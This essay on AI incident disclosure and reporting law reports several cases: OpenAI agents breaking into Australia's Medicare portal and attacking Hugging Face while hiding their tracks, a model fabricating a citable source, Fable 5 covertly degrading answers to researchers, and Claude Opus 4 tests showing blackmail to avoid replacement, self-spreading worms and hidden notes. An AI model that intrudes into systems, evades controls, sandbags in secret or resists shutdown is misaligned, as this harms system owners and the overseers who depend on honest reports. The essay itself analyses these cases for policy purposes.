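In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent found a way to run its own commands on the Medicare site's server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the Australian government later released to reconstruct what happened next.

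| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
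| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| Late September | The prime minister tells the public |
| 23 November | A minister releases almost 100 pages of messages |

The agent read internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. But for the 83 days before OpenAI told the owner, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. OpenAI knew about the flaw for at least 29 of those days.

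OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Services Australia confirmed the flaw five days after the email arrived, which suggests OpenAI didn't need to investigate for a month before warning it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, more or less conceded this at a parliamentary hearing in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him saying the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

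It was reasonable to keep the flaw from the public until somebody had fixed it, but that didn't justify keeping it from Services Australia. In computer security, the owner of the system is the first person to tell.

The messages also show that officials may want an incident kept quiet. On 18 September, three days after the portal went offline, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides consented. He may have wanted time to check for further damage. But the minister's briefing also listed media considerations, and staff in her office were worried that OpenAI might announce the incident first. If OpenAI had accepted the condition, the people responsible for a weak website could have vetoed telling the public about the breach.

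The attack on Hugging Face became public much faster. It took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed it and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its account, and published a full technical report in August. METR also published an investigation of what the agents had done.

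This report was much more thorough than the email to Services Australia, but OpenAI had less choice about whether to speak. Hugging Face could have kept investigating and named OpenAI itself. The Australians didn't know anything had happened, so they depended entirely on OpenAI to tell them.

They also depended on OpenAI to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare incident because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review billions of past training and testing runs. A rule requiring companies to report incidents within 15 days of discovering them would have had no effect before August, because OpenAI hadn't yet discovered anything. Reporting rules therefore need to come with a duty to search for incidents. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI was now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would monitor the training of new models more closely. In *How we will do better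 for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to identify and disclose such incidents.

The German wiki incident raised a more serious worry, that a company might silence its own staff. Fortune (2026) describes a Reuters story in which unnamed OpenAI employees said they had known about the agents on the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. That denial doesn't cover the claim about executives, and outsiders can't easily establish who is right.

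OpenAI's reporting framework should help with simpler cases. Any employee can flag an incident, and the safety and alignment teams investigate it. But the company still decides what to publish. The framework also has a track with no deadline, meant particularly for complex cases involving third parties, who may need a warning most urgently. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been on that track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

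One of the first six reports described an October 2025 test in which a model failed to find a source, uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it. OpenAI published that report eleven months after the test. It warned readers not to treat the reports as evidence of how often such incidents happen. The company could provide better evidence by publishing how many incidents employees flagged, how many its investigators confirmed and how many it chose not to describe.

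### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. When the model refused a question about hacking or biology, or passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic told the user. According to its system card, Fable 5 would give less effective answers to some requests about building advanced AI, such as designing the early stages of a model's training or the chips to run it on. The methods included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic did not notify users when this happened.

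The model's system card disclosed the restriction, although Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the documentation hadn't. The card is long, and few users would read it closely. Even someone who had read it couldn't know whether a particular bad answer was deliberate.

Secretly giving a researcher a worse answer does more harm than refusing. Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 to implement two training methods, and it gives her a worse version of the second without telling her. She may conclude that the second method doesn't work, publish that and discourage others from trying it. If the model had refused, she would have lost an afternoon and used something else.

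The practice angered AI researchers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "shockingly hostile". Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect said Anthropic seemed to be telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*.

Within days, Anthropic apologised and said it had made the wrong trade-off. It would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give programmers using the model through their own software a reason for any refusal. The limits remained. Anthropic said it had introduced them to stop foreign adversaries from getting ahead of the United States in developing chips and language models, according to Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*.

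Security is a reasonable argument for hiding a safeguard. An attacker who sees a refusal can rephrase the request until it gets through, but one who receives a slightly worse answer may not realise there is a safeguard to get around. This might justify keeping secret exactly which words trigger a filter for weapons research.

It is a much weaker justification for Fable 5's limits, because they affected ordinary researchers and Anthropic's competitors. *Behold Mythos!* compares the policy to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to write competing programs. Anthropic may have been sincerely worried about national security, but the limits would also have protected its business, and users couldn't tell the two motives apart. In Kant's terms, the policy didn't survive publicity, since Anthropic gave up the hidden part almost immediately after users understood it.

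### When candour is punished

Companies also have a reason to say less about their models' bad behaviour. Anthropic's 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes a test in which the model worked for a fictional company. The model read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. When testers prompted it to think about the long-term consequences, it often threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer left it running.

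The card also included the conclusions of Apollo Research, an outside group that had advised against releasing an early version. BNN Bloomberg's *New AI model left hidden notes for itself* (2025) quotes Apollo's finding that this version had tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo added that the attempts would probably not have worked. Anthropic said the released version had additional safeguards.

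Headlines focused on the blackmail. Some people said the results made them distrust both the model and the company, and Sharon Goldman, a columnist for Fortune, thought the reaction might lead other developers to keep quiet. She mentioned that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card and that Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. But both happened before the reaction to Claude Opus 4, so they are better evidence that companies already had other reasons to publish little.

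Goldman's worry is still sound, because a company that tests carefully will find more embarrassing behaviour. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models that each do something alarming in one test out of 500. A company that runs 1,000 tests has about an 86% chance of seeing the behaviour, while one that runs ten has about a 2% chance. If both publish everything they find, the company that tested less will probably have the more reassuring report.

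Investors may react too. Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price in early trading on the day of the November Axios report, according to IBTimes UK. The timing doesn't show that the report caused the fall, but executives will probably remember the fall when they decide how much to say next time.

Developers could make candour less risky by always publishing how many tests they ran and how the testers set up each scenario. Readers can interpret the blackmail more sensibly if they know that testers designed the scenario to leave the model only two bad options. Laws can also help by requiring the same disclosures from every company, so that an honest one doesn't stand out.

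### What the law requires

By late 2026 the main disclosure laws required companies to publish general information and send some of the more sensitive material only to officials. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which amendments made similar to SB 53, takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them.

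| Rules | What the public gets | What only officials get | What companies may cut from public documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model | Incident reports, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Trade secrets, and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Incident reports, on a shorter deadline | Much the same |
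| EU, AI Act and code of practice | A summary of the training data and, where needed, summaries of the safety plan and model report | The full safety plan and model report, and reports of serious incidents | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |

SB 53 applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

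A company doesn't need to publish a separate report on a model it uses only internally. Instead, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An official could therefore learn about a model like Model 2 even if its developer told nobody else.

California requires developers to report what its law calls a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's normal deadline is 72 hours. The California reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary.

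The definition of a critical incident is narrow. It covers loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, if either leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Medicare break-in hurt nobody and probably wouldn't qualify. The Hugging Face attack comes closer, because the agents evaded controls and tried to hide what they had done, but the developer would have to judge whether the risk had materially increased.

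The EU's code sets deadlines for a first report that range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. At the Australian hearing, Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. A rule requiring developers to promptly tell the owner of any system their models enter without permission would cover the Medicare case without anyone having to decide whether it was catastrophic.

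Redactions are easier to check in the documents required by California's SB 53 than in many voluntary reports. A company that redacts one of these documents has to describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as it can do so safely, and keep the full version for five years. But trade secrets are one of the permitted grounds, so a company may lawfully remove information that would help a rival but not an attacker. The public will know that the company cut something, but only someone with the full version can judge whether it needed to.

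Penalties also affect what companies disclose. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. If admitting an incident publicly would cost a company $5 million in sales, the fine alone won't be enough to make it disclose, even if it is certain to be caught. A confidential report to officials would cost it almost no sales, so a small fine may be enough. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. A fine that large should influence a company's decision, if regulators are willing to impose it.

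### Protection for people who speak

Fines work only if somebody finds out about the violation, and employees are often the only people who can. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and regularly inform directors about the reports.

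These protections may not cover an engineer who happens to see something alarming. They also give no special protection to people who talk to journalists, as the employees in the Reuters and Axios stories did. EU law is somewhat broader, because its general whistleblower rules can protect people who go public if officials fail to act in time or the danger is imminent.

Protecting every leak would be risky. An employee who gave a newspaper the weights of a dangerous model could do enormous damage while sincerely believing that the public deserved them. The unilateralist's curse applies here, since any one of a large company's thousands of employees might misjudge what is safe to reveal. A channel to a competent official lets an employee raise a concern without deciding alone what to make public.

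A reporting channel has to reach people who can act on the warning. Congressman Greg Casar responded to the Axios report by saying that Americans deserve to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm. A legislature can make their concerns public with less danger than a newspaper, because it can hear the technical details in private and publish a summary of what worries the witnesses. If officials receive a warning and do nothing, the employee needs a protected way to say so publicly without giving the details.

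### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies as part of his plan to slow the development of the most advanced models. Anthropic committed to doing this unilaterally, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This could cover much of what the laws leave out, because the evaluators could examine models before their release, as well as models the company never meant to release.

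Evaluators could also compare what the company publishes with what its staff know. An evaluator with access to the incident list could check whether six published cases were typical, and one with the data behind the system card could see which tests the company had left out. None of this requires publishing dangerous instructions.

The September pledges were only promises, and much will depend on the terms. Evaluators may be reluctant to criticise a company that picks them, pays them, can remove them at any time and must approve whatever they write. An evaluator who had spent a year gaining a company's trust would have a lot to lose by publishing one unwelcome finding. An independent fund could pay evaluators instead, and a contract could guarantee their access for several years.

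METR's investigation of Anthropic, for which it had access to the company before the findings became public, shows both the value and the limits of this approach. Outsiders would have struggled to establish on their own how much AI progress had sped up. Because of Anthropic's redactions, they still had to trust METR on the most alarming part, though that is better than having to trust Anthropic alone.

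Confidential review can probably replace publication of exploits, recipes and the methods testers use to draw out dangerous abilities. A few dozen competent people with different backgrounds can find most of the mistakes in such material, and the rest of the public has little legitimate use for it.

Confidential review doesn't warn the people who need to act on a danger. A secret report read by an evaluator at OpenAI won't prompt a hospital's IT staff to install updates faster. Officials who receive a warning may not pass it on quickly either. When a minister's office asked nine days after OpenAI's email arrived, Services Australia still had not told the country's AI Safety Institute, the official body with the most relevant expertise.

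The public also needs enough information to judge the people who do the checking. Australians learned how slowly their officials had reacted because a senator requested the documents and a minister tabled them in parliament. If the matter had stayed between OpenAI and the agency, each could have assured the other that the impact was low, and nobody would have known to ask why the email had sat unread for a day and a half.

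Embedded evaluators should therefore be free to publish a short statement at fixed intervals without the company's approval. It could list what they examined and what the company refused to show them, give the totals behind the published examples, and record any redaction they thought unjustified. A company might reasonably ask them to keep the redacted material secret, but it has no comparable reason to hide their disagreement.
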